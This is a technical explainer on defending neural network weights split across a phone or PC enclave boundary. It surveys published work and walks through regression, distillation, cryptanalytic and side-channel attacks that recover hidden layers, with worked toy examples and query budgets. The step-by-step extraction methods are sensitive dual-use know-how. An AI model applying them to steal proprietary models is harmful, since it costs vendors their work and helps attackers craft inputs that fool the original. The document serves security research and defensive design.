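# Defending model weights at the enclave boundary with rounding, noise, label-only outputs and rate limits

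## What a divided network exposes and what an attacker wants from it

A divided neural network runs on a user's phone, laptop or embedded board, with some of its layers inside protected hardware and the rest in ordinary memory. Companies divide networks so that the device can do the computing without its owner learning the weights, the numbers that training produced. Local computing keeps the user's data on the device, avoids the round trip to a server and works without a connection. It also gives everyone who installs the app a copy of the network. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which most mobile apps left their networks unprotected, while others encrypted the files but had to decrypt them into memory, where an attacker could copy them.

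Protected hardware closes that gap for whatever runs inside it. But values still have to pass between the protected and open parts of the network, and an attacker can sometimes work out the hidden weights from those values.

### Layers, weights and activations

A network passes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights A and adds a list of constants b, the biases, to get Ax + b. One row of A and its entry in b make up a neuron, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The layer then applies a fixed function, the nonlinearity, to each result. The usual choice in work on weight theft is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, which become the next layer's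 input. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which apply one small table of weights at every position in the picture. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) points out that a convolution can always be written as a matrix product, so Ax + b covers these layers too.

Without a ReLU between them, two consecutive layers would compute A₂(A₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (A₂A₁)x + (A₂b₁ + b₂), which is equivalent to a single layer. With the ReLU, the network is piecewise linear, so its output follows one linear formula until some neuron's sum crosses zero, and then follows another.

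### Why only part of the network goes inside

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of the processor whose memory the device's owner and operating system cannot read. On phones the standard version is Arm TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal world for the operating system and apps and a secure world for small trusted programs. The network arrives encrypted. In *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the vendor's server supplies the decryption key only after checking a signed report that the genuine enclave is running.

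Memory is the first obstacle to the obvious design, which puts the whole network inside the enclave. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that TrustZone can mark only a few regions of memory as secure (eight, for example), and each must be one unbroken stretch. That suits a program that stores keys, but Llama 3.1 8B, a language model small enough for a phone, needs 7.5 GB for its weights even at 8 bits per weight. On a development board with 16 GB of memory, half of it already in use, Wu and colleagues found that allocating an unbroken 8 GB took 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for an ordinary allocation.

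Speed is a worse problem. Phone makers assign the neural processing unit, the chip's accelerator for this kind of arithmetic, to the normal world, so code in the enclave has to run on the general-purpose cores. For a prompt of 128 tokens (word fragments), Wu and colleagues measured 30.06 seconds of computation inside the enclave and 1.94 seconds outside. For computers with graphics cards, *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a slowdown of up to 50 times. Some graphics cards have a protected mode, but according to the same paper, one of them, Nvidia's H100, cost about $30,000 in June 2024, when a consumer RTX 4090 cost less than $2,000.

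So designers divide the network between the enclave and an accelerator. Some split it once and keep one end in the enclave. Others split it in many places, keeping the nonlinear steps in the enclave and sending the heavy matrix products to the accelerator. The nonlinear steps are under 5% of the computation, according to a figure cited by Li and colleagues.

The case for dividing a network has weakened recently. Wang and colleagues ran entire language models inside TrustZone by giving the enclave its own small accelerator driver and loading weights in step with the computation. The first word of output took 5.2% to 28.3% longer than on a similarly optimized system outside the enclave. A vendor who can run the whole model this way has no intermediate values to defend. But this requires changes to the system software that an app developer cannot make alone. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues,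 2026), a survey of security for AI on mobile devices, finds that phones still lack a widely adopted way to run networks in an enclave without special effort from developers.

### One inference, value by value

A toy network has two inputs, three layers of two neurons each, and two final scores, "cat" and "dog". The designer leaves layers 1 and 3 in the open and puts layer 2, with its ReLU, in the enclave. The boundary is where values pass between the enclave and the open part of the device. Layer 2 is the shielded block here, but in a larger design the block might be several consecutive layers.

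| Value | Numbers | Can the owner read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 2) | Yes |
| Layer 1 weights; biases | (1, 1), (2, −1); 0, 1 | Yes |
| Layer 1 activations, entering the enclave | (3, 1) | Yes |
| Layer 2 weights; biases | (2, −1), (−1, 1); 0, 1 | No |
| Layer 2 sums before ReLU | (5, −1) | No |
| Layer 2 activations, leaving the enclave | (5, 0) | Yes |
| Layer 3 weights; biases | (1, 2), (0.5, −1); 0, 1 | Yes |
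| Scores for cat and dog | (5, 3.5) | Yes |

The vectors (3, 1) and (5, 0) are exposed activations, which are intermediate values that an attacker can read at the boundary. The zero in (5, 0) reveals only that the second neuron's sum was not positive. The 5 is the first neuron's exact sum, so the owner knows that 3w₁ + 1w₂ + b = 5, where only w₁, w₂ and b are unknown. Two more suitable inputs that keep this neuron's sum positive give the owner enough equations to solve for all three.

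The owner can also bypass layer 1. Software outside the enclave passes in the vector (3, 1), but the owner controls that software and can pass in (−7, 40) instead, which layer 1 could never produce because of its ReLU. Li and colleagues describe an attacker who changes the enclave's input slightly and observes how its output changes. Unless the enclave checks its input, an attacker can query a layer in the middle of the network as easily as one at the front.

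### What the attacker can do

In the usual threat model, the attacker is the device's owner or malware that has taken over the operating system. Mao and colleagues assume the attacker controls the operating system, the graphics card and all memory outside the enclave, and can make unlimited queries on any inputs. *TBNet* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also gives the attacker a record of every data transfer between the enclave and the rest of the device. Li and colleagues limit the number of queries to less than 1% of the number of training examples, but assume more background knowledge. Their attacker can infer the network's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers, and can download a public network of the same family. This is realistic because developers often start from a public network and adjust it with private data, which leaves many hidden weights close to the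 published ones.

Mao and colleagues have the stronger argument on the query budget. No outside party can limit how often owners query the model on their own phones, so a cap exists only if the enclave enforces one.

All these designs leave out side channels, such as timing and power consumption, and most leave out physical attacks on the chip. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier work that recovered a network's weights from the power draw of the microprocessor running it. Nothing done to the values at the boundary would stop that attack.

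An attacker who has the boundary values can rebuild what the enclave hides in three ways. One is a regression attack, which solves for a layer's weights from pairs of its inputs and outputs, as in the toy network. If the values are slightly inaccurate, the attacker collects extra pairs and takes the weights that fit them best.

Cryptanalytic extraction recovers weights from chosen queries by using the exact structure of the network's function. The attacker looks for inputs that put one hidden neuron exactly at its switching threshold, because the bend in the output there depends on that neuron's weights. Carlini and colleagues assume 64-bit outputs and a piecewise linear nonlinearity such as ReLU.

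Distillation trains a copy to imitate the hidden layers' outputs without recovering their weights. Liu and colleagues describe the version that works at the boundary, in which the attacker records the activations entering and leaving the enclave and trains substitute layers on those pairs. The substitute layers only approximate the originals, but the method does not need exact activation values.

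### Three measures of a copy

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the copy gets right. Fidelity is the share on which the copy and the original give the same answer, right or wrong. Functional equivalence means the copy gives the same output as the original on every input, within a stated error.

Suppose the original model labels 90 of 100 test photographs correctly. A copy that labels all 100 correctly has 100% accuracy and 90% fidelity. A copy that gives the same 100 answers as the original, including its ten mistakes, has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity. That second copy may still disagree with the original very often on pictures of random static, in which case it is not functionally equivalent.

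The gap is large in practice. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and gave the attacker the original's training setup. The copies agreed with the original on 93.4% of test pictures but on only 60.2% of uniformly random inputs. Starting the copies from the same random weights as the original and training them on the data in the same order raised the two figures only to 93.7% and 65.7%.

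Carlini and colleagues make the strictest measure precise. Two networks f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

Pr over x in S of [ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

ε is the tolerated error, and δ is the share of inputs allowed to exceed it. One attack extracted a network of about 100,000 parameters, and the copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 2⁻²⁵, or 0.00000003.

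An attacker who wants a working product for free needs accuracy. One who wants to craft inputs that fool the original needs fidelity, because an input that fools a faithful copy is more likely to fool the original. A functionally equivalent copy serves both purposes as well as the original would.

### Why the exact weights are out of reach, and why that hardly matters

Suppose layer 3 of the toy network is also in the enclave, so that the owner sees only (3, 1) go in and the scores come out. Doubling the weights and bias of the first neuron in layer 2 makes it produce 10 instead of 5. If the two weights that layer 3 applies to it are then halved, from 1 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.25, the scores are still 5 and 3.5. The same change works with any positive factor c, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). Swapping the two neurons, along with their layer 3 weights, also leaves the scores unchanged. Jagielski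 and colleagues conclude that no attacker who sees only inputs and outputs can identify the exact weights of a ReLU network. The most such an attacker can recover for each hidden neuron is its signature, which is its weights and bias up to one common scale factor, and the order of the neurons is the attacker's choice.

Rescaling and reordering do not protect the network, because the resulting network gives the same output as the original on every input. The attacker can run it, sell it or train it further.

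The ambiguity also applies only to neurons whose activations stay inside the enclave. In the original division, (5, 0) crossed the boundary, so the owner saw each neuron's output at its true size and position. The recovered weights would then be the actual ones.

### The best a boundary defense can do

The black-box baseline is what an attacker achieves when the whole network is inside the enclave and only its final answer is visible. Li and colleagues treat it as the upper bound on the protection any divided network can offer. An attacker facing a divided network can ignore every exposed activation, feed in ordinary inputs and read the final answers. Any attack that works against a fully enclosed network therefore also works against a divided one that gives the same answers and has the same query limit.

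Measurements sometimes seem to break this rule. Li and colleagues attacked their own design, which keeps all privately trained weights inside the enclave. For one image network, their copy reached 19.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, while the baseline attack reached 24.38%. The attacker could have run the baseline attack instead, so the lower accuracy must come from a weaker attack.

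The black-box baseline also varies with what the attacker has. Jagielski and colleagues, also working on CIFAR-10 but with a different network, gave their attacker the training images without labels and the probabilities the network returned. With 250 queries, the copy reached 87.98% accuracy, against 95.75% for the original. A network that is "as safe as a black box" can therefore have little protection if the attacker has good data, and a fair comparison has to give the attackers in both settings the same data, queries and form of answer.

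Five defenses are meant to push the attacker back toward that baseline or to lower the baseline itself. The choice of which layers to hide together determines where activations are exposed and how much computation lies between one exposed point and the next. Rounding restricts exposed values to multiples of a fixed step, which removes the fine digits that exact methods depend on. Adding noise shifts each exposed value by a random amount. In a variant called masking, the enclave remembers the secret random values and subtracts them when the result returns. Returning only a hard label reveals the winning class but not the scores, which helps only if the shielded block ends the network, because any open layers after it need the full activations. Rate limits cap the number of queries. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists query monitoring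 among the tools of cloud providers, who can watch traffic from their own servers. On a device, the enclave has to keep the count itself, while the attacker controls everything around it.

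## Which layers go inside the enclave

The first defense is the choice of which layers to hide together, and it determines what the owner can calculate. Here, a linear layer means only the step Ax + b, without the nonlinearity that follows. The table compares five placements, assuming values cross the boundary without rounding, noise or masks. The last column gives the number of input–output pairs a regression attack needs for a hidden layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs.

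| Inside the enclave | What the owner can read | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| A nonlinearity only | The weights on either side of it | None |
| One linear layer | Its inputs and outputs | 513 |
| A linear layer and the nonlinearity after it | The layer's inputs, and its outputs after the nonlinearity | 513 for a sigmoid, about 1,150 for ReLU |
| Linear layer, nonlinearity, linear layer | The first layer's inputs and the second layer's outputs | Plain regression fails |
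| A deeper block | The block's first inputs and last outputs | Plain regression fails |

### Only the nonlinearity inside

Mao and colleagues compare twelve earlier designs, five of which keep only the nonlinear layers in the enclave. The accelerator outside then needs the weights, and the owner can read its memory. These designs therefore disguise the weights, for example by scaling and shuffling them, and the enclave corrects the results the accelerator returns.

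The disguises have a poor record. ArrowCloak, a leading one, adds a different multiple of one secret direction to each column of weights. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, removed that direction using only the disguised weights and the public network the vendor had started from. The attack made no queries, and the rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack that recovers every weight of a language model whose enclave reuses a fixed stock of noise vectors.

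Even a perfect disguise of the weights would leave another leak, which Mao and colleagues describe in arguing for their own system, Amulet. A nonlinearity has no weights, but its outputs can reveal its inputs, which are the true outputs of the linear layer before it. If the owner can also see that layer's inputs, they have enough data for a regression attack, despite the disguise. An enclave that computes the nonlinearity in secret and then releases the plain result therefore hides very little. Amulet keeps the intermediate values disguised throughout the network, including in the nonlinearities, and the enclave handles only the input and the final answer.

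Shen, Qi and colleagues (2022) had to close a version of this leak in their own design, *SOTER*, which multiplies a layer's weights by a secret number before sending them to the graphics card. Suppose that number is 3 for layer 2 of the toy network, where the sums are (5, −1). The enclave receives (15, −3), divides by 3, applies ReLU and releases (5, 0). The owner can then divide 15 by 5 to recover the secret number. Shen and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the outgoing values by a second secret number, so that the division gives only a combination of the two.

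### One linear layer inside

If the designer puts the linear layer in the enclave and leaves the nonlinearity outside, the weights are hidden, but the layer's full inputs and outputs cross the boundary.

Take one neuron with d inputs. Its output is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,

which has d + 1 unknowns: d weights and a bias. Each input–output pair gives one linear equation, so d + 1 pairs are enough, as long as no equation is a combination of the others. An attacker who can choose the inputs has an easy way to arrange this. The all-zero input returns b, and an input with a single 1 in position j returns w_j + b. An attacker who cannot choose can record ordinary activations and solve the system on a computer. The same pairs serve every neuron in the layer, because all the neurons receive the same inputs.

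Now suppose the outputs are slightly wrong. Let X be a table with n rows, each holding one input vector followed by a 1. Let y be the list of n observed outputs, θ the list of unknowns (the weights and then the bias), and e the list of errors, so that y = Xθ + e. Least squares picks the values that make the squared mismatches add up to as little as possible:

θ̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, which misses the truth by θ̂ − θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀe.

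If the errors are independent, with average zero and typical size s, the typical error in each weight is s times the square root of the matching diagonal entry of (XᵀX)⁻¹. For independent inputs with average 0 and variance 1, XᵀX is close to n times the identity matrix once n is much larger than d, so the error is about s/√n. With fewer pairs, a correction matters. Solving for d + 1 unknowns uses up d + 1 equations, and only the remaining n − d − 1 help to average out the errors. The error per weight is therefore about

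s / √(n − d − 1).

For normally distributed inputs, the exact average has n − d − 2 in place of n − d − 1, but the difference is negligible once there are a few dozen spare pairs. At n = d + 1 the formula divides by zero. The attacker can still solve the equations, but has no spare pairs to average out the errors, and an unlucky set of inputs can magnify them enormously.

The 512-input layer has independent inputs with average 0 and variance 1, and its weights have a typical size of 1/√512, or about 0.044. Each output adds up 512 terms whose variances average 1/512, so the outputs have a typical size of 1. The layer has 262,144 weights and 512 biases, or 262,656 unknowns. Each input-output pair gives the attacker 512 equations, so 513 pairs give as many equations as unknowns, and the attacker recovers the layer up to the computer's arithmetic error.

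If each output is off by about s, the error in a weight as a fraction of its typical size is

r = s · √(512 / (n − 513)).

With 1,025 pairs the square root equals 1, so outputs that are wrong by 10% give weights that are wrong by 10%. Reducing the weight error to 1% takes 51,713 pairs, because a tenfold gain in precision requires a hundred times as many spare pairs. On new inputs of the same kind, the stolen layer's outputs also differ from the original's by about r.

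By the same formula, inputs ten times larger make the error in the recovered weights ten times smaller, if the errors in the outputs stay the same size. A defense that adds errors of a fixed size therefore also needs the enclave to reject oversized inputs.

Convolutional layers take fewer queries to recover. A convolution with 64 input channels and a 3 × 3 window has 576 weights and a bias for each output channel. It applies them at every position, so one query on a 32 × 32 activation map gives up to 1,024 equations for each output channel's 577 unknowns. In principle, a single varied input is enough to recover the layer.

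Unlike independent random numbers, real activations barely vary in some directions, which makes the equations nearly redundant. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into an extreme case in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*. They attacked systems that expose the same values but protect the linear layers with cryptography instead of an enclave. The client computes the nonlinearities in the open, on shuffled activations. To undo the shuffling, they needed almost identical activation vectors, which made the equations badly conditioned, so small numerical errors grew large in the solution. They compensated by using 16 times as many queries as the largest layer dimension (32,768 queries for Pythia-70m, a small language model) and discarding the directions that varied least.

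The stolen weights typically differed from the originals by 0.0001 to 0.01, so they were not quite good enough to use directly. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 31.81 to 44.46 for Pythia-70m and from 21.11 to 47.92 for GPT-2. At most six minutes of further training reduced it to 32.43 and 21.15, close to the original values. The researchers estimated that the queries would cost under a dollar per model at commercial prices. Both models are small, and the researchers report that recovery gets less accurate as models grow.

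Some enclave designs come close to this placement. In *TensorShield* (2025), Sun, Jiang and colleagues shield only the linear layers that are most useful to someone stealing the model, and argue that the nonlinear layers need no protection because they have no trainable parameters. When a critical linear layer runs inside the enclave, their rules allow the nonlinearity that follows it to run outside. TensorShield masks some of the values that cross the boundary, but it chooses them by how much they reveal about which examples were in the training data, not by how much they reveal about the weights. Sun and colleagues tested the design against an attacker who trains a substitute network on a limited number of the model's answers. That test does not cover an attacker who reads unmasked values on both sides of a hidden linear layer and solves for its weights.

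### A linear layer and the nonlinearity after it

Moving the nonlinearity inside the enclave as well can hide the raw sums, but ReLU hides only the negative ones. As in the toy network, a positive output is the neuron's exact sum, so it still gives the attacker a linear equation. A zero output gives no equation, so the attacker drops that pair for that neuron and keeps it for the others.

In the 512-input example, with zero biases, each of the 512 neurons is positive for about half of all random inputs. An attacker needs 513 positive outputs from each neuron, and about 1,150 random inputs are usually enough, so ReLU slightly more than doubles the number of queries. With imperfect outputs, roughly n/2 replaces n in the error formula. The attacker can't recover a neuron that is never positive on the inputs they try, but that neuron also contributes nothing to the network's answers on those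 inputs.

Other nonlinearities can be worse for the defender. Any function that always increases has an inverse, so an attacker can recover the sum from every output. For the sigmoid, y = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the inverse is z = ln(y/(1 − y)). *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) lists six common activation functions: sigmoid, tanh, softplus, ELU, SELU and ReLU. Only ReLU has a flat stretch, where different sums give the same output.

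Inverting a function on paper assumes exact outputs, however, and a sigmoid squeezes large sums into a tiny range near 1. A small error ε in the output y becomes an error of about ε/(y(1 − y)) in the sum z. For sums between −1 and 1, that is only four or five times ε. At z = 10 it is about 22,000 times ε, and above about 17.3 the output rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit floating point. The attacker can avoid large sums by feeding in small inputs.

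GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that GPT-2 uses, dips to about −0.17 before rising, so a negative output could come from two different sums. A positive output can come from only one, so the attacker can keep only those, as with ReLU. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities and gives the same result if every score rises by the same amount. The logarithms of the probabilities reveal only the differences between scores, but that is enough to build a copy of the layer that returns the same probabilities. Max pooling, which releases only the largest of several neighboring values, is harder to attack because the attacker does not know which sum came through. An attacker who chooses the inputs can avoid this problem by making one position dominate.

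### Linear layer, nonlinearity, linear layer

With a second linear layer inside, the owner sees x go in and z come out, where

z = A₂ · ReLU(A₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Regression needs the input and output of a single linear layer. Here the owner has only the input of the first layer and the output of the second, because the values between them never leave the enclave.

If layers 2 and 3 of the toy network are in the enclave, the owner sees layer 1's activations go in and the scores come out. The inputs (3, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 2) give cat scores of 5, 3 and 4. Solving three equations in three unknowns gives 2x₁ − x₂, which fits all three scores exactly. But it predicts −1 for the input (1, 3), whose true cat score is 6. The prediction is wrong because the second hidden neuron was off for the first three inputs, so its weights had no effect on their scores. For the fourth input, it was on and the first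 neuron was off.

With 512 inputs and 512 hidden neurons, there can be 2⁵¹² patterns of on and off neurons, each with its own linear formula. Random inputs almost never share a pattern, so an attacker who collects 513 pairs has one equation from each of 513 different systems. If the inputs are normally distributed, the weights random and the biases zero, the best single linear formula leaves about 27% of the output's variance unexplained however many pairs the attacker collects, compared with none for a single linear layer.

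This defeats only plain regression. An attacker who chooses inputs very close together can keep every hidden neuron in the same state and solve for the formula that holds there, which gives the product of the two weight matrices. Stronger attacks start by comparing such formulas on either side of a neuron's switching threshold, and they do recover blocks of this kind.

A block gets this protection only if a nonlinearity lies between two hidden linear layers. Two adjacent linear layers amount to one, so they do not qualify. Batch normalization, a rescaling step common in image networks, uses fixed numbers after training, so it can be folded into the weights of the layer before it, as Mao and colleagues show. A block that starts with a nonlinearity and ends with one linear layer does not qualify either, because the attacker can see the block's input and apply the nonlinearity to it outside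 the enclave. In all these cases, the attacker only has to solve for a single linear layer.

### Deeper blocks

Each extra hidden layer adds unknowns without giving the owner any more values to read. In the 512-wide example, a block with two linear layers has 525,312 hidden parameters and a block with four has 1,050,624, but each query still returns 512 outputs. Plain regression already fails at two layers, so more layers can help only by slowing down the other attacks.

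Protecting a block at the end of the network has another advantage. Its output is the network's answer, and the enclave can release only part of that answer. In *TBNet*, Liu and colleagues apply this idea to the whole network by running one branch in the open and another in the enclave. After each layer, the open branch sends its activations into the enclave, which adds them to its own. The enclave returns only the final prediction, so the attacker sees many inputs to the hidden branch but no intermediate outputs to pair with them. However, the vendor has to retrain the network to split what it has learned between the branches.

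An attacker can read every layer left outside the enclave, however many layers are inside it. Shen and colleagues found that attackers built better substitute models as a design left more layers unprotected, so enclosing a deep block of layers in the wrong place can protect the model less than the block's size suggests.

### What joint shielding costs

Hiding linear layers and their nonlinearities in the enclave moves the heavy multiplications from the graphics card to the CPU. Shen and colleagues found that a network running entirely inside an enclave had up to 36.1 times the latency of an unprotected one on a graphics card. At that worst-case ratio, enclosing a block that takes 10% of the network's running time on the card would make the whole network about 4.5 times slower, and enclosing one that takes 25% would make it almost 10 times slower. These are rough estimates that ignore the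 time spent crossing the boundary.

Joint shielding does reduce switching, because a block of consecutive layers needs only one trip into the enclave and one out. Shen and colleagues compared their design, SOTER, which spreads individual operations between the enclave and the graphics card, with their implementation of AegisDNN, which moves whole runs of layers. On ResNet-152, a deep image network, switching took 25.98 milliseconds for SOTER and 7.12 for AegisDNN. On VGG19, which has a simpler structure, both took about 0.8 milliseconds. In SOTER, sending 20% of the eligible operations to the graphics card was sometimes slower than sending 10%, because scattering the operations required more switching.

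Memory is the tighter limit on small devices. One 512 × 512 layer takes about 1 MB at 32 bits per weight, so a block of two takes 2 MB, but real layers are much larger. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 stages, each with a linear–GELU–linear block that goes from 768 values to 3,072 and back. Each block needs about 19 MB, and all 12 need 226 MB. Sun and colleagues tested on two boards with TrustZone. Even after they enlarged the enclave's share of memory, it had 64 MB on a HiKey960 and 32 MB on a Raspberry Pi 3B+. The enclave would have to load blocks like GPT-2's one at a time, which takes longer.

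On the HiKey960, Sun and colleagues found TensorShield on average 4.32 times faster than Occlumency, which runs the entire network in the enclave, and 5.85 times faster than GroupCover, which keeps only the nonlinearities inside and sends disguised linear layers out. The largest speedups were 16.89 times over Occlumency and 25.35 times over GroupCover. By those averages, GroupCover was slower than Occlumency even though it does the least arithmetic in the enclave. It also ran out of enclave memory on some networks. Sun and colleagues explain that a phone's graphics chip has little advantage over its processor on small layers, so disguising values and moving them across the boundary can take more time than offloading saves.

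The gains from splitting a network vary considerably with the hardware. On a Raspberry Pi 3, TBNet needed up to 2.45 times less enclave memory than a fully enclosed network but was at most 1.22 times faster. On a laptop with a separate graphics card, Amulet ran 8 to 9 times faster than a fully enclosed network but still took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected one. Mao and colleagues could not time fully enclosed transformers, the type of network behind language models, because they did not fit in that laptop's enclave.

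On a phone-class device, running two linear layers and the nonlinearity between them inside the enclave looks practical if the layers are small. The argument for keeping linear layers outside the enclave is much stronger on a machine with a powerful graphics card.

### When the enclave itself leaks

All of this assumes that the owner sees nothing inside the enclave. Spielman and colleagues tested that assumption on SGX, an enclave technology that Intel has dropped from consumer processors but still supports on servers. SGX hides memory contents, but an attacker who controls the operating system can watch which memory pages the program uses and pause it after every instruction. Researchers call this a controlled channel.

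The weak point was the activation function. Standard math libraries compute the exponential using different code paths depending on the size of the number, and the paths take different numbers of instructions. An attacker who can tell which path ran learns roughly how large a neuron's sum is. The attacker can then adjust the input until the path changes, which shows that the sum has just reached a known value. This gives one linear equation in the neuron's weights and bias, even though the enclave has released no intermediate values.

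Spielman and colleagues ran a network that predicts insurance costs inside an SGX enclave. It had 11 inputs and 100 neurons in its first layer, each applying the exponential function. They recovered all 1,200 of that layer's weights and biases with an average error under 1%, using about 20 runs of the network per weight after initial calibration. Deeper layers were harder because the attacker has to control their inputs through the earlier layers. For instance, a sigmoid outputs only values between 0 and 1, which may be too small to push the next layer's sums to a point where the route changes. The researchers recovered deeper parameters only partially and under specific conditions.

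The whole network was inside the enclave in this experiment, so a better choice of layers would not have helped. The attack bypasses the boundary and makes a hidden nonlinearity a source of equations again, which sealing it between two linear layers is meant to prevent. ReLU can leak too, since some implementations use a conditional jump that depends on the sign of the sum. An attacker who watched that jump would learn when a sum crosses zero, which is enough to find the neuron's signature.

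The remedy is to write activation functions that execute the same instructions and access the same memory for every input, as cryptographic libraries do. Spielman and colleagues found that popular machine learning libraries mostly don't do this, and they suspect that speed is one reason. A vendor who puts a block in an enclave therefore has to check the code that runs there as well as its outputs.

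## Recovering a block that hides its nonlinearities

Plain regression cannot recover a block that runs a linear layer, a ReLU and a second linear layer inside the enclave, but cryptanalytic extraction can. Researchers developed this kind of attack against remote services that return scores, so most published results come from that setting.

### Flat pieces and creases

If a ReLU block has two inputs, the graph of one of its outputs looks like folded paper, with flat pieces that meet at straight creases. Each hidden neuron stays either on or off throughout a piece. Along a crease, one neuron's sum is exactly zero, and every input there is a critical point for that neuron.

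Let J be the table of slopes on one piece, with a row for each output and a column for each input. For the block z = A₂ · ReLU(A₁x + b₁) + b₂,

J = A₂DA₁,

where D has a 1 on its diagonal for each neuron that is on and zeros everywhere else. When the input crosses the crease of one neuron, a single entry of D changes. The contributions of all the other neurons cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

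J(on side) − J(off side) = c·w.

Here w is the row of A₁ containing the neuron's input weights, and c is the column of A₂ containing its output weights. Every row of the difference is a multiple of w, so an attacker who measures the slopes on both sides of a crease learns w up to a scale factor. The bias follows from w·x + b = 0 at the critical point, which completes the signature.

### Two neurons by hand

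If layers 2 and 3 of the toy network are in the enclave, the owner can choose (x₁, x₂) and read the cat and dog scores. The owner holds x₂ at 1 and raises x₁. A few queries on each linear piece give the score formulas along that line, and one more query with a slightly different x₂ gives the slope in x₂.

| Range of x₁, with x₂ = 1 | Cat score | Dog score | Cat slopes in x₁ and x₂ | Dog slopes in x₁ and x₂ |
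|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 4 − 2x₁ | x₁ − 1 | (−2, 2) | (1, −1) |
| 0.5 to 2 | 3 | 2x₁ − 1.5 | (0, 1) | (2, −1.5) |
| Above 2 | 2x₁ − 1 | x₁ + 0.5 | (2, −1) | (1, −0.5) |

The first two cat formulas agree at x₁ = 0.5, so (0.5, 1) is a critical point. Across that point, the cat slopes change by (0, 1) − (−2, 2) = (2, −1), and the dog slopes change by half as much, (1, −0.5). Both changes are multiples of (2, −1), the first neuron's weights. The neuron's input is zero at the critical point, so 2 × 0.5 − 1 + b = 0, and the bias b is 0.

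The other critical point is (2, 1), where the cat slopes change by (2, −2) and the dog slopes by (−1, 1). The attacker records the weights (2, −2) and solves 2 × 2 − 2 × 1 + b = 0 to get a bias of −2. The true neuron has weights (−1, 1) and bias 1, so this signature is off by a factor of −2. The factor of 2 is harmless, but the minus sign would make the copied neuron active where the original is inactive.

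To check the second neuron's sign, the attacker moves both ways from (2, 1) along a line that leaves the first neuron's sum unchanged. At (3, 3) the cat score rises from 3 to 5. At (1, −1) it stays at 3, so the second neuron must be off there. But the recorded signature gives 2 × 1 − 2 × (−1) − 2 = 2 at (1, −1), which would mean the neuron is on. The attacker therefore flips the signature to (−2, 2) with bias 2. The same test on the first neuron confirms its sign.

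Only the last layer remains. The attacker can now calculate the copy's hidden activations for any input, and the scores are a linear function of them. The inputs (3, 1), (1, 3) and (0.5, 1) give activations (5, 0), (0, 6) and (0, 3) and cat scores 5, 6 and 3. The cat score therefore has weights 1 and 1 and a bias of 0. The same method gives the dog score weights 0.5 and −0.5 and a bias of 1. The second neuron's original weights were 2 for cat and −1 for dog. The copied neuron's weights are half as large, but its activation is twice as large, so the two networks give the same scores on every input. With more than the minimum number of pairs, the attacker uses least squares.

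### Measuring the slopes

Carlini and colleagues built on earlier attacks against networks with one hidden layer, mainly by making the method precise and extending it to deeper networks. They search for critical points along random lines. If the slope differs between the two ends of an interval, the interval contains a critical point, and they keep halving it until they locate the point. If the slopes match, they discard the interval.

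That shortcut can miss creases. In the toy network, the dog score has a slope of 1 both below 0.5 and above 2, so a search that compared only those two slopes would miss the two creases in between. The cat score has slopes of −2 and 2 in the same regions, so comparing them reveals the creases.

At a critical point x\*, the attacker can measure a neuron's weights in any direction d from three nearby queries:

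[f(x\* + εd) + f(x\* − εd) − 2f(x\*)] / ε = c·|w·d|,

where ε is a small step and f is one output. The ordinary slopes cancel and only the bend remains. At (0.5, 1) the cat score gives 2 in the x₁ direction and 1 in the x₂ direction, which are the sizes of the two weights without their signs. A third measurement in the direction (1, 1) gives 1. If the weights had the same sign it would give 3, so the signs are opposite, which fixes the ratio at 2 to −1.

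"Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models" reports copying a 100,000-parameter network with about 3 million queries. The copy's output was accurate to 2⁻²⁵. An earlier attack, which the paper uses for comparison, took about 1.2 million queries, but its copy's score was wrong by as much as 34.

### Peeling a deeper block

In a block with several ReLUs in sequence, a crease can belong to a neuron in any hidden layer, and the attacker can't tell which layer from a single critical point. Carlini and colleagues treat every crease as if it came from the first layer and look for repeats. Two critical points of the same first-layer neuron give the same weights up to scale. A crease from a deeper layer bends wherever it crosses a first-layer crease, so its critical points usually give different directions. The attacker needs well over N·ln N critical points, where N is the number of hidden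 neurons, for each neuron to turn up at least twice. A block with two hidden layers of 512 neurons has N = 1,024, so the attacker needs well over 7,000 critical points.

Once the attacker knows the first layer's signatures and signs, they can calculate its activations for any input and treat the second layer as the new first layer, which is called layer peeling. But from the second layer on, the attacker can no longer change a layer's inputs one at a time, because those inputs are the previous layer's outputs. Carlini and colleagues instead make small random changes to the block's input, calculate how these change the recovered layer's activations, and solve a system of linear equations for the weights.

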